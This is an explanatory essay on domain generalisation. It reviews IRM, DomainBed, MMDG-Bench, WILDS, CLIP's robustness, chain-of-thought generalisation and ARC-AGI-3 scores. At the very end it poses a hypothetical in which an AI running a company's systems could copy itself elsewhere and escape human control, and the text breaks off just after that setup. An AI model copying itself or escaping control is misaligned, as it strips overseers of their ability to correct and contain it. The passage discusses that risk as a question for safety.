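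With several training domains, the set can consist of those domains, which gives the min-max rule from the previous section. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, this amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the domains. In the smoke example, the min-max rule still relies on the dose, because the dose is an excellent predictor at both hospitals. If the set also contained hospitals with every possible prescribing policy, the best worst-case rule would ignore the dose. Arjovsky and colleagues aim for good worst-case performance over a set of this kind, made up of all interventions that leave the average effect of the causes on the label unchanged and keep the label's noise within limits. The causal methods therefore also depend on a choice of set, but they define it by what may change instead of by how far.

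### Invented domains

Qiao and colleagues cannot search every distribution within a given distance when they train a neural network, so they generate a few difficult ones. They start from a training image and repeatedly change its pixels in the direction that most increases the model's loss. One term in the objective keeps the network's internal features close to those of the original image, and another pushes the new image away from anything in the training set. The model then trains on the original images and several of these "fictitious" domains.

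The altered image keeps its old label. The formula gives any change of label an infinite penalty, but the program does not check whether the old label still fits. In an extended version of the work, *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source*, Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021) explicitly assume that the label stays the same if each step is small enough. But a few extra strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and a slightly denser shadow can make an image of a healthy lung look like one of a diseased lung. The method also cannot prepare a model for a new definition of pneumonia, since that would give old films new labels.

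In other methods, researchers choose the changes by hand, which is called data augmentation. For example, *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BiSDG, a method that uses five artificial domains. Each domain combines three transformations, such as rotating, shifting and slanting the image, or changing its colours and contrast. One part of the system learns to recognise objects in the original images. A second part learns to summarise the style of a batch of images and adjusts the first part's features so that recognition also works on the artificial domains.

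After training on 10,000 MNIST digits, BiSDG averaged 82.7% on four other collections of digits, compared with 49.3% for ordinary training. On photographed house numbers, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 70.1%. These figures may be somewhat flattering, because the settings used were also the ones that scored best in a separate check on one of the four target collections. After training on photos of 345 kinds of object, BiSDG recognised 43.1% of paintings but only 7.1% of quick line drawings. Heidari and colleagues compare most earlier single-source methods to a lottery, because those methods tend to do well on targets that resemble the altered training images and badly on others. They designed BiSDG to overcome this problem, but its accuracy still varied widely between targets.

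Designing transformations by hand requires predicting what will change. Training on blurred and brightened X-rays of adults prepares a model for a new scanner, but no rotation or change of contrast can turn an adult's X-ray into a child's.

A generator trained on other data can supply what transformations can't. The method of Xu and colleagues uses a text-to-image model to draw the training categories in new styles, learning each style to differ from those already used. On a set of photos, art, cartoons and sketches, it raised average accuracy from 46.6% to 72.7% when a model was trained on one style and tested on the other three. The largest gain came when the only training images were sketches. In that case, adding images generated from the prompt "a photo of a [category name]" raised accuracy from 27.5% to 66.9%, before the method had learned any new styles. One of the three test domains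 consisted of photos, and the generator had learned from outside data what photos of these objects look like. It would have no such images to learn from for a disease that appears next year.

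## Do these methods beat ordinary training when tested fairly?

Papers that propose a specialised method usually report that it beats ordinary training. Researchers check such claims with the leave-one-domain-out test, in which they hold out one of their existing domains as the unseen target. With labelled films from four hospitals, for example, they train on three and test on the fourth, repeat this until each hospital has been the target, and average the four scores. The test's weak point is how a method's settings are chosen.

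### Choosing settings without target data

Settings include the learning rate, the length of training and the weight of IRM's penalty. Engineers normally try several values and keep the ones that do best on a validation set from the target distribution. Domain generalisation offers no such set, and researchers who tune on the hidden hospital use the very labels that the method must do without. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some papers did not describe how they had chosen their settings at all. They compared three procedures:

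- Training-domain selection sets aside part of each training domain and keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on those parts combined. It assumes that the target resembles the training domains.
- Held-out-domain selection hides each training domain in turn and keeps the settings that do best on the hidden ones. It assumes that all domains are random draws from one meta-distribution.
- Target selection uses labelled cases from the target. It is not a valid test, but it hints at what a method could do with better settings.

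The choice matters most for the coloured digits on which IRM first succeeded. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all targets.

| How the settings are chosen | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | Ordinary training, seven data sets | IRM, seven data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain selection | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Held-out-domain selection | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
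| Target selection | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM's large advantage appears only when researchers can use data from the target domain to choose settings. When the link between colour and label is reversed in the target domain, a model that relies on colour does best on validation images from the two training domains, so training-domain selection favours settings that preserve that reliance. Held-out-domain selection sets aside one of the two training domains, so it compares settings using models trained on a single domain, where IRM has no second domain to learn from.

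### DomainBed

These figures come from DomainBed, the testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, using the same tests on seven sets of images, including rotated digits, animals photographed by automatic cameras, and objects in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each method and target, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 networks.

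Ordinary training beat the best published results on four well-known data sets by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, more data augmentation and careful tuning, but acknowledge that these might have helped the competing methods too. When all nine methods had the same advantages, their averages under training-domain selection ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%, with ordinary training at 67.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three selection procedures. Changing the selection procedure changed ordinary training's score by up to 5.1 points, much more than changing the method did, although most of the change came from the coloured digits.

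Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, objected that 20 combinations and three repetitions were far too few to tune deep networks reliably. They used linear classifiers on fixed image features, where a single number limits the model's complexity, and tried many closely spaced values of it. Held-out-domain selection then matched or beat training-domain selection, the opposite of what DomainBed had found. On the animal photos it reached 45.4% against 38.8%. It also chose simpler models, as their theory predicts, because a model can overfit to a few training domains just as it can to a few training examples. They suggest that many specialised methods help, when they do, by limiting complexity, which an engineer can also do by tuning ordinary training.

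Later work supports this. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training by adjusting its length, use of validation data, starting weights and regularisation. These changes raised performance by more than 5% on five standard data sets, enough to overtake all the leading specialised methods on DomainBed's data. A two-point gain over an untuned baseline is therefore very little evidence that a new method is better than ordinary training.

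Progress has also been slow where researchers kept the network fixed. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) reviewed over 40 methods for labelling street scenes that are trained on computer-generated images and tested on real ones. With one standard network, the best score had risen by only 0.9 points since early 2023, while switching to networks with broader pretraining raised scores far more.

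### MMDG-Bench

The most extensive recent comparison tested models that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced MMDG-Bench, for which they trained 7,402 networks on 95 cross-domain tasks. They compared nine methods, including ordinary training, on six data sets, with the same data splits, networks and training budgets for every method. For each method and data set, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, chose among them by training-domain selection, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

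The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on several domains. The kitchen clips show actions such as cutting and washing in three kitchens, and the second data set shows actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters. Both action rows use video and sound. The third data set has vibration and sound recordings of a motor at four speeds, and the last combines English opinion videos with clips from Chinese films and television.

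| Task | Ordinary training | Average of eight specialised methods | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | 59.78 | 62.75 | 64.87 | 71.05 |
| Actions by humans, animals, cartoons | 68.93 | 69.56 | 70.95 | 92.81 |
| Motor faults | 69.90 | 73.16 | 78.23 | 99.87 |
| Sentiment | 65.63 | 64.31 | 66.60 | 75.22 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. The sentiment analysis results support this, since the best method leads ordinary training by less than a point and four of the eight do worse. The second row does too, because the lead of 2.02 points is not much larger than the standard deviation between random seeds (1.59 for ordinary training and 1.26 for the best method). But the conclusion understates the gains for kitchens and motors. Seven of the eight methods beat ordinary training on each, and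 a gain of 8.33 points in finding motor faults would matter to a factory.

But the factory would have to pick the right method in advance. The "best" column shows the winner chosen after the target scores are known, and the winner changes from task to task. The next table ranks four of the nine methods on the same tasks. MOOSA, MBCD and GMP are specialised methods that try, in different ways, to keep one kind of signal from dominating the others.

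| Method | Kitchens | Humans, animals, cartoons | Motor faults | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSA | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MBCD | 1 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| GMP | 6 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Ordinary training | 8 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

MBCD ranked first on the kitchen data and last on the motor data. MOOSA is a less safe choice than this table suggests, because its advantage depended on the network. When Dong and colleagues repeated the two action tasks with transformer networks, MOOSA scored about one point below ordinary training on both. Its first place in sentiment analysis also depended on one of the two targets. It beat ordinary training by 2.4 points on the Chinese videos but lost by 0.45 on the English ones.

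Small disturbances can also change the methods' ranking. SimMMDG came second on humans, animals and cartoons, but fell to seventh, behind ordinary training, when the test videos were out of focus.

Some methods have more settings to search than others, which weakens Dong and colleagues' argument that their limited search handicaps every method equally and so cannot explain the small gains. NEL has five settings of its own and ordinary training has none, so ten random trials cover NEL's possibilities much more thinly. Including the default settings reduces this problem but does not remove it.

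### What the gap to a target-trained model measures

A model trained on data from the target speed identifies the motor's condition correctly 99.87% of the time, compared with 69.90% for ordinary training on the other speeds. The higher score shows that the recordings at each speed contain enough information to recognise the faults. The lower score therefore comes from training at other speeds, not from noisy recordings or ambiguous labels.

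A model may be less accurate on the target than on its training domains simply because the target cases are harder, so that gap alone doesn't show how much the change in domain hurt it. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give the example of a detector trained to find ears of wheat in European fields and then used in North America. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, even a model trained there would miss more of it. They recommend testing the model trained in Europe and the one trained in North America on the same North American cases.

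We cannot infer from the gap how much a better method could gain without target data, because part of the gap may depend on facts that only the target data contain, like the diagnoses of the children in worlds A and B. MOOSA closed 28% of the gap for motors and 8% for humans, animals and cartoons, but nobody knows how much of either gap could be closed without target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised the same question about DomainBed and had no upper bound.

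The target-trained score is not a strict upper limit either. In the kitchen with the fewest clips, the target-trained model reached only 60.23%, less than three points above ordinary training on the other two kitchens. Training on more clips from that kitchen, or adding the clips from the other two, might have raised the score.

### Shifts that researchers did not design

Shifts from photos to cartoons or sketches, or in the colours of digits, are convenient for experiments, but few people need a classifier that handles them. Koh and colleagues therefore built WILDS from ten data sets whose shifts arise in real use. They compared ordinary training with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, a version of the min-max rule. They chose settings using domains that were in neither the training set nor the final test set.

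Higher scores are better in the table, but the measure differs from row to row.

| Task | Domains in the data set | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | 5 hospitals | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals in automatic photos | 323 cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Biological activity of molecules | 120,084 core structures | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
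| Land use from satellites | 16 years × 5 regions | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic online comments | 16 demographic groups | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Ordinary training was best or nearly best on every task except the comments. The tumour scores varied by 6 to 8 points between repeated runs, so the order in that row is uncertain. The comments differ from the other tasks because every group in the test also appears in training, and only the proportions change. Group DRO gives more weight to the rare groups. CORAL and IRM also sampled those groups more often, and Koh and colleagues attribute the two methods' gains on this task to that sampling.

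The satellite task is the closest to predicting the future, since its test images come from later years than its training images. None of the three methods beat ordinary training's 32.3% in the worst region. Including some of the later images in training raised that figure to 48.6%.

WILDS cannot show how often a shift harms performance, because Koh and colleagues selected data sets with large drops and left out others with small drops, such as one on object recognition for self-driving cars in different places. The large drops do leave plenty of room for a better method to show a gain.

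### Are there simply too few domains?

Perhaps the methods fail only because they are trained on too few domains to learn what stays the same across them. DomainBed's data sets have between three and six domains, and MMDG-Bench trains on two or three at a time. Theoretical analyses treat each domain as roughly one example, and IRM can need more domains than there are spurious features.

Adding domains helps ordinary training. In MMDG-Bench, its average accuracy on motor faults rose from 42.63% with one training speed to 69.90% with three, a gain more than three times that of the best specialised method. In the kitchens, going from one domain to two added 8.53 points, compared with 5.09 from the best method. With a single training speed, all nine methods scored between 1.75% and 18.14% on the hardest motor transfer, where guessing among the six motor conditions would score about 17%.

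Dong and colleagues advise engineers to look for another varied source of data before another algorithm. The advice is sensible, but each extra domain also added training cases, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* reports a similar pattern on three sets of images. The gap between target error and training error generally shrank as the number of training domains grew, with two exceptions, one of them when photos were the target.

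These results show that more domains help, but not that they help the specialised methods catch up with ordinary training. WILDS is evidence against that, because hundreds of cameras and tens of thousands of molecular structures did not give IRM or Group DRO an advantage. But the number of domains can mislead when each contains few cases. The 437,929 molecules average fewer than four per core structure, so a comparison of the best predictors for two structures is mostly noise. This is a weaker explanation for the camera results, because each camera supplies over 600 photos on average. A fair test of whether more domains help the specialised methods catch up would need many domains with many cases in each, and would increase the number of domains while holding the total amount of data fixed.

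### Three readings of the results

One reading is that the specialised methods do not work. This would explain why ordinary training remains competitive in DomainBed and in nearly all of WILDS, and why IRM does so badly outside the coloured digits. Even under target selection, IRM's average on DomainBed's other six data sets was 1.8 points below that of ordinary training. But this reading does not easily explain why most of the specialised methods helped with motor faults and kitchens.

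Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks cannot show the gains, partly because they report averages. *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that two algorithms can have similar averages but perform very differently on individual domains. Pretraining can also obscure the gains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of the problem does not address pretrained weights, and a network that starts with knowledge of photos has an advantage when photos are the hidden domain.

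The more serious complaint is that many benchmarks contain no harmful spurious features. Models with higher accuracy on the training domains usually have higher accuracy on the target too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If models gained their training accuracy from features that fail in the target, higher training accuracy should go with lower target accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* concludes that data sets showing this pattern do not test what their designers intended. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a suitable test requires non-causal correlations that reverse or become much weaker in the target.

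The test sets may also hide the failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of target cases on which models with higher training-domain accuracy did worse. They found coherent groups that sometimes made up more than half of the test set. A method that helped on those cases and hurt on the rest could look no better than ordinary training. This is only a possibility until someone compares the methods on such groups, and it would not explain losses as large as IRM's on the animal photos.

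The third reading is that each method helps with one kind of shift, and the tests mostly contain other kinds. In the coloured digits, for example, replacing a single training domain removes most of the problem that IRM was meant to solve. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) compares two versions of the dataset, each with four domains. In both, the hardest target is the domain where colour matches the label in 10% of images. In the first version, colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 70% of images in the three training domains. Colour is right 80% of the time on average and the digit's shape 75%, so ordinary training learns colour and fails on the target. In the second version, the training figures are 90%, 80% and 20%. Colour now averages 63%, which is worse than shape, so ordinary training is much less likely to rely on colour.

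If the target domain is a mixture of the training domains, a model's error on it is a weighted average of its errors on those domains, and ordinary training may already be close to optimal. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) observes that researchers had tested most methods on digits with an artificial spurious correlation, the shift many of these methods were designed to handle.

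The third reading fits the evidence best. It explains IRM's success on coloured digits, Group DRO's 14-point gain on rare groups of commenters, and why the methods rank differently on kitchen and motor data. It is also the least convenient reading for engineers, who must know what kind of shift is coming before they choose a method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that assumptions about the shift cannot be tested in advance. A hospital can hold out its most recent year of films and compare the methods on them, but this shows only which method would have handled last year's change.

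## Does training on very broad data remove the problem?

An engineer who cannot tell which kind of shift is coming could try to cover every kind in training. Developers of large models come close to doing this. They first train a network on a vast collection of web text or captioned images, a stage called pretraining. Engineers then adapt the network to a particular task with a smaller labelled set, which is called fine-tuning. In their review of methods for labelling street scenes, Schwonberg and Gottschalk describe how this changed the field. Older methods tried to extract general features from the training domain, while newer ones assume that the pretrained network already has such features and try to preserve them. The hope is that much of the web contains so many domains that few targets are new to a model trained on it. (Later events are an obvious exception.)

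### Coverage and extrapolation

Training on broad data can improve a model's results on a target by covering more of the target, or by teaching the model features that also work on cases the data does not cover. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of the cases that resemble its training data and on 60% of unfamiliar cases, and unfamiliar cases make up 40% of the target. Its overall error is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% = 27%. Broader data might reduce the share of unfamiliar cases to 5%, lowering the overall error to 7.75%. Better features could achieve the same overall error without extra coverage, by lowering the error on unfamiliar cases to about 12%.

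Both improved models would get the same score on this target. On a target of only unfamiliar cases, the model with broader coverage would still be wrong 60% of the time, while the model that extrapolates better would be wrong only 12% of the time. Schwonberg and Gottschalk make a related point about methods that add real photos when the task is to generalise from computer-generated scenes to real ones. They consider this sensible in practice, but say it bypasses the real problem.

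### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a text, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest, so it needs no labelled examples of the task.

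ImageNet is a standard set of photos in 1,000 categories. Most networks trained on it lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a newer set of photos from the same categories, while CLIP loses about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. They used a measure called effective robustness:

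ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f)).

Here β is the accuracy expected on the new set from an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy as f. Subtracting β removes the advantage a model has simply because it is better at the original task.

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr texts for 463,622 ImageNet photos. A CLIP model trained on these photos and texts was about as robust as a network trained on the same photos with ordinary labels. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random part of a data set lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the more diverse training distribution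 was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

Training on diverse images could help a model do well on tests by teaching it general features, or by including the kinds of image that appear in the tests. LAION, a public web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) therefore retrained CLIP after deleting, for each test sketch, every web image that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet training photo did. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images.

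After the deletion, accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on photos would have scored about 14%. The small drop seemed to be evidence of better extrapolation, but many other drawings were still in the training set, such as sketches of cats when the test picture was a sketch of a dog.

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photos from "renditions", such as drawings, paintings and clip art. Using these classifiers, they found that the training set left after the 2023 deletions still contained at least 11 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of equal size, and also removed images of the wrong style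 from the test sets.

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photos | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photos, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photos, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most of the rendition tests, the model trained only on photos had about 40% of the accuracy of a web-trained model of the same size. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so adding more photos did not make up for the missing renditions.

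CLIP did extrapolate somewhat, since guessing among hundreds of categories would give an accuracy below 1%, far less than 17.8%. Models trained on more photos also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But about 5% of the images that the filter accepted as photos in a test were something else, so a few renditions may have helped the photo-only model.

The two experiments are compatible if CLIP can combine a familiar style with a familiar object. Training on sketches of cats and photos of dogs might teach it to recognise a sketch of a dog, much as additive models fill in a missing combination of ward and age group. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 but did not test it. The 2024 experiment covers only one change of style, in models much smaller than today's largest, though the researchers expect the pattern to hold for larger training sets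 and other domains.

### What pretraining adds to domain generalisation scores

Many recent domain generalisation methods start from CLIP, so their scores may largely reflect what CLIP had already learned. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined this on five of DomainBed's data sets in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* Before any fine-tuning, they measured alignment, meaning how closely an open version of CLIP matched each test image with the name of its correct category. They discarded the images with the lowest scores, because many were mislabelled, and split the rest into well-aligned and poorly aligned groups. Alignment predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar image.

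| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuned on all domains, including the target | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse on both groups. CLIPood and MIRO, which limit how far fine-tuning can move the network from its pretrained state, both improved on CLIP. Their advantage over ordinary training was larger than in most of the earlier comparisons. However, Teterwak and colleagues used recommended settings for every method and did not tune ordinary training as carefully as *ERM++* did.

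CLIPood's accuracy is 27.6 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones, but the poorly aligned images are also harder. Their objects tend to be smaller, and even the model trained on the target domain loses 15.2 points. The gap between the two models is therefore more informative, and it grows from 6.3 points on well-aligned images to 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Most of this gap comes from the animal photos taken by automatic cameras, where CLIPood recognised 19.9% of the poorly aligned images and the target-trained model recognised 83.2%. On the other four data sets, the gap averages 0.4 points for well-aligned images and 7.6 for poorly aligned ones.

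Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods rely on pretrained features instead of learning new general ones. That is slightly too strong, since CLIPood gained 9 points over CLIP on the poorly aligned images. But broad pretraining did not prepare the network for animals photographed at night or half hidden by plants, and training on the other cameras helped little.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

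Retraining a large model without a given domain is expensive. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make an already trained CLIP model forget DomainNet, a collection of photos, paintings, sketches and clip art. They trained the model until a classifier could no longer easily distinguish its features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise. At the same time, they continued its normal training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other knowledge. They trained a control model on the captioned images alone.

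| Test | Original CLIP | Control | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet photos | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Average of 33 data sets, without DomainNet | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Compared with the control, the model lost 11.7 points on DomainNet's sketches but only 0.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, so the procedure seems to have removed something specific to DomainNet and left most of the model's knowledge of sketches intact. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos by 3.2 points, although it was meant to preserve that knowledge. For both reasons, retraining on filtered data is a more reliable way to create an unseen domain.

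Son and colleagues then fine-tuned the altered model on ImageNet and tested it on all 33 data sets. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet from 48.8% to 69.8% but lowered the average from 45.5% to 43.6%. MIRO raised ImageNet accuracy further, to 74.1%, but lowered accuracy on a set of art, cartoons and other renditions from 52.7% to 33.2%. Staying close to a pretrained network may help less when that network lacks the relevant knowledge, although the damage from unlearning could also have contributed to the poor results.

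Son and colleagues' own method, CLIP-DCA, trains the network to recognise an image's style separately from its category, using generated images in 512 styles. It averaged 52.1%, compared with 49.0% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same ImageNet photos and captioned images. But they compared settings by average score on the same 33 data sets, and other settings scored as low as 49.0%. Part of the gain therefore comes from target selection, the invalid procedure from the DomainBed comparison.

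### New combinations of familiar reasoning steps

The same question about coverage applies to language models, with reasoning steps in place of images. A model's training data may include every step of a problem but not the whole sequence. If the model writes out its intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning), it can handle the problem one familiar step at a time. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, worked out when this is enough to solve the whole problem.

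Suppose a task takes T steps and the model writes k tokens at each. Let R_i be its average loss on step i when all earlier steps are correct, and let B be the largest loss possible on one token. Then its loss on the final answer satisfies

R_task ≤ (Bk / ln 2) × (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T).

The proof looks for the first mistake.

1. If the chain goes wrong, some step is the first wrong one. Until then, the model was working from correct intermediate results, so the chance of a wrong chain is at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step.
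2. When the model picks a wrong token, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that token is at least ln 2. Averaged over the k tokens of the step, the loss is at least (ln 2)/k.
3. A low average loss on a step therefore means that mistakes there are rare, and rare mistakes at every step keep the final loss low.

If each of nine steps goes wrong 1% of the time, for example, at most 9% of the chains contain a mistake. The model needs no examples of the complete task, provided that the text written so far contains everything the next step requires and the steps come from the same distributions as in training. If a step's distribution has changed, the bound gains an extra term, which is the largest difference that any predictor in the class could have between its loss on the old distribution and its loss on the new one. Like the divergence in the earlier bound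 on target error, this term can be very large for a rich class.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on strings built from six symbols. Each task was to apply a sequence of operations to a string, such as reversing or rotating it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training tasks | Steps written out | 3-step tests | 5-step tests | 7-step tests | 9-step tests |
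|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three steps | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

Writing out the steps let the model solve tasks three times as long as any it had trained on. It also let the model use an operation in new combinations. When reversal appeared only in one-step training examples, the model still solved 87.1% of nine-step tests, compared with 5.5% without written steps. Average accuracy on seven-step tests fell from 85.4% to 67.6% when the written steps left out the remaining operations and the current input, as expected if the text must contain everything the next step needs.

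The scores also suggest that the other condition did not fully hold. The model trained on single steps solved 91.8% of three-step tests. If each step had remained equally reliable, it would have solved 0.918³, or 77%, of nine-step tests, but it solved 22.3%. The model had trained on the same operations, but only in lists of one, whereas a nine-step task begins with a list of nine. Training on lists of three and five operations removed most of the loss.

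Nobody can easily verify that every step in solving a real problem is familiar. A forecast about 2035 may combine ordinary arithmetic with a judgement about an institution that does not exist yet, and the theorem gives no useful bound on the error of that judgement. The analysis also leaves out reinforcement learning and searching among several answers, two common ways of improving reasoning models.

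### Unfamiliar games

A more direct way to test models on new tasks is to invent the tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must experiment to learn what the actions do and what the goal is. The games avoid language and outside knowledge. People could solve all of them, but leading AI models scored below 1% in March 2026.

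That figure depends on how many actions the models took, so it is not the percentage of games they solved. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a completed level is (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1%. The highest score at launch was 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

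Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows results on ARC Prize's standard setup.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The July score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Fable 5.2 score comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in another post the same month. Scores on the previous version of the test rose similarly. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and Opus 5 scored 90.4% about fourteen months later.

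Part of the difference between models' scores comes from the software around them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same OpenAI model scored 7.8% when the setup discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% when the setup kept the reasoning and summarised older material. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a similar setup. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that its successor achieved a perfect score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A low score on the standard setup can therefore result from poor memory of the game so far as well as from difficulty with new rules.

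ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games, and the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. These results refute the claim that such models can only repeat solutions from their training data.

But developers knew by then what kind of task to prepare for. In the random-draw model, each game is a new domain, but developers can train on similar games drawn from nearly the same meta-distribution. Even the launch scores did not come from a completely blind test, because ARC Prize had shown an early version in the summer of 2025.

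Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, give some idea of how much this preparation matters. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre, though one cannot tell from the scores what data Anthropic used.

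Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a far lower total score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Both accounts are consistent with some real extrapolation, but distinguishing it from preparation would require results on many games of kinds that developers had not anticipated.

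Unlike domain generalisation, ARC-AGI-3 also gives a model data from the target. The model sees how the new game responds to each action and can correct its account of the rules before acting again. This is a good sign for uses in which a model can experiment safely after deployment, but a model making a forecast about 2035 cannot do so.

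## Do goals learned in training hold in situations that cannot be rehearsed?

A model playing an unfamiliar game can try an action, see the result and try again. Some situations don't allow this, because a single wrong action would do permanent harm. Suppose a company lets a very capable AI run its computer systems, which gives the AI a real opportunity to copy itself elsewhere and escape human control. The company needs the AI not to take it, but cannot safely find out in advance whether the AI will.

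### No second attempt

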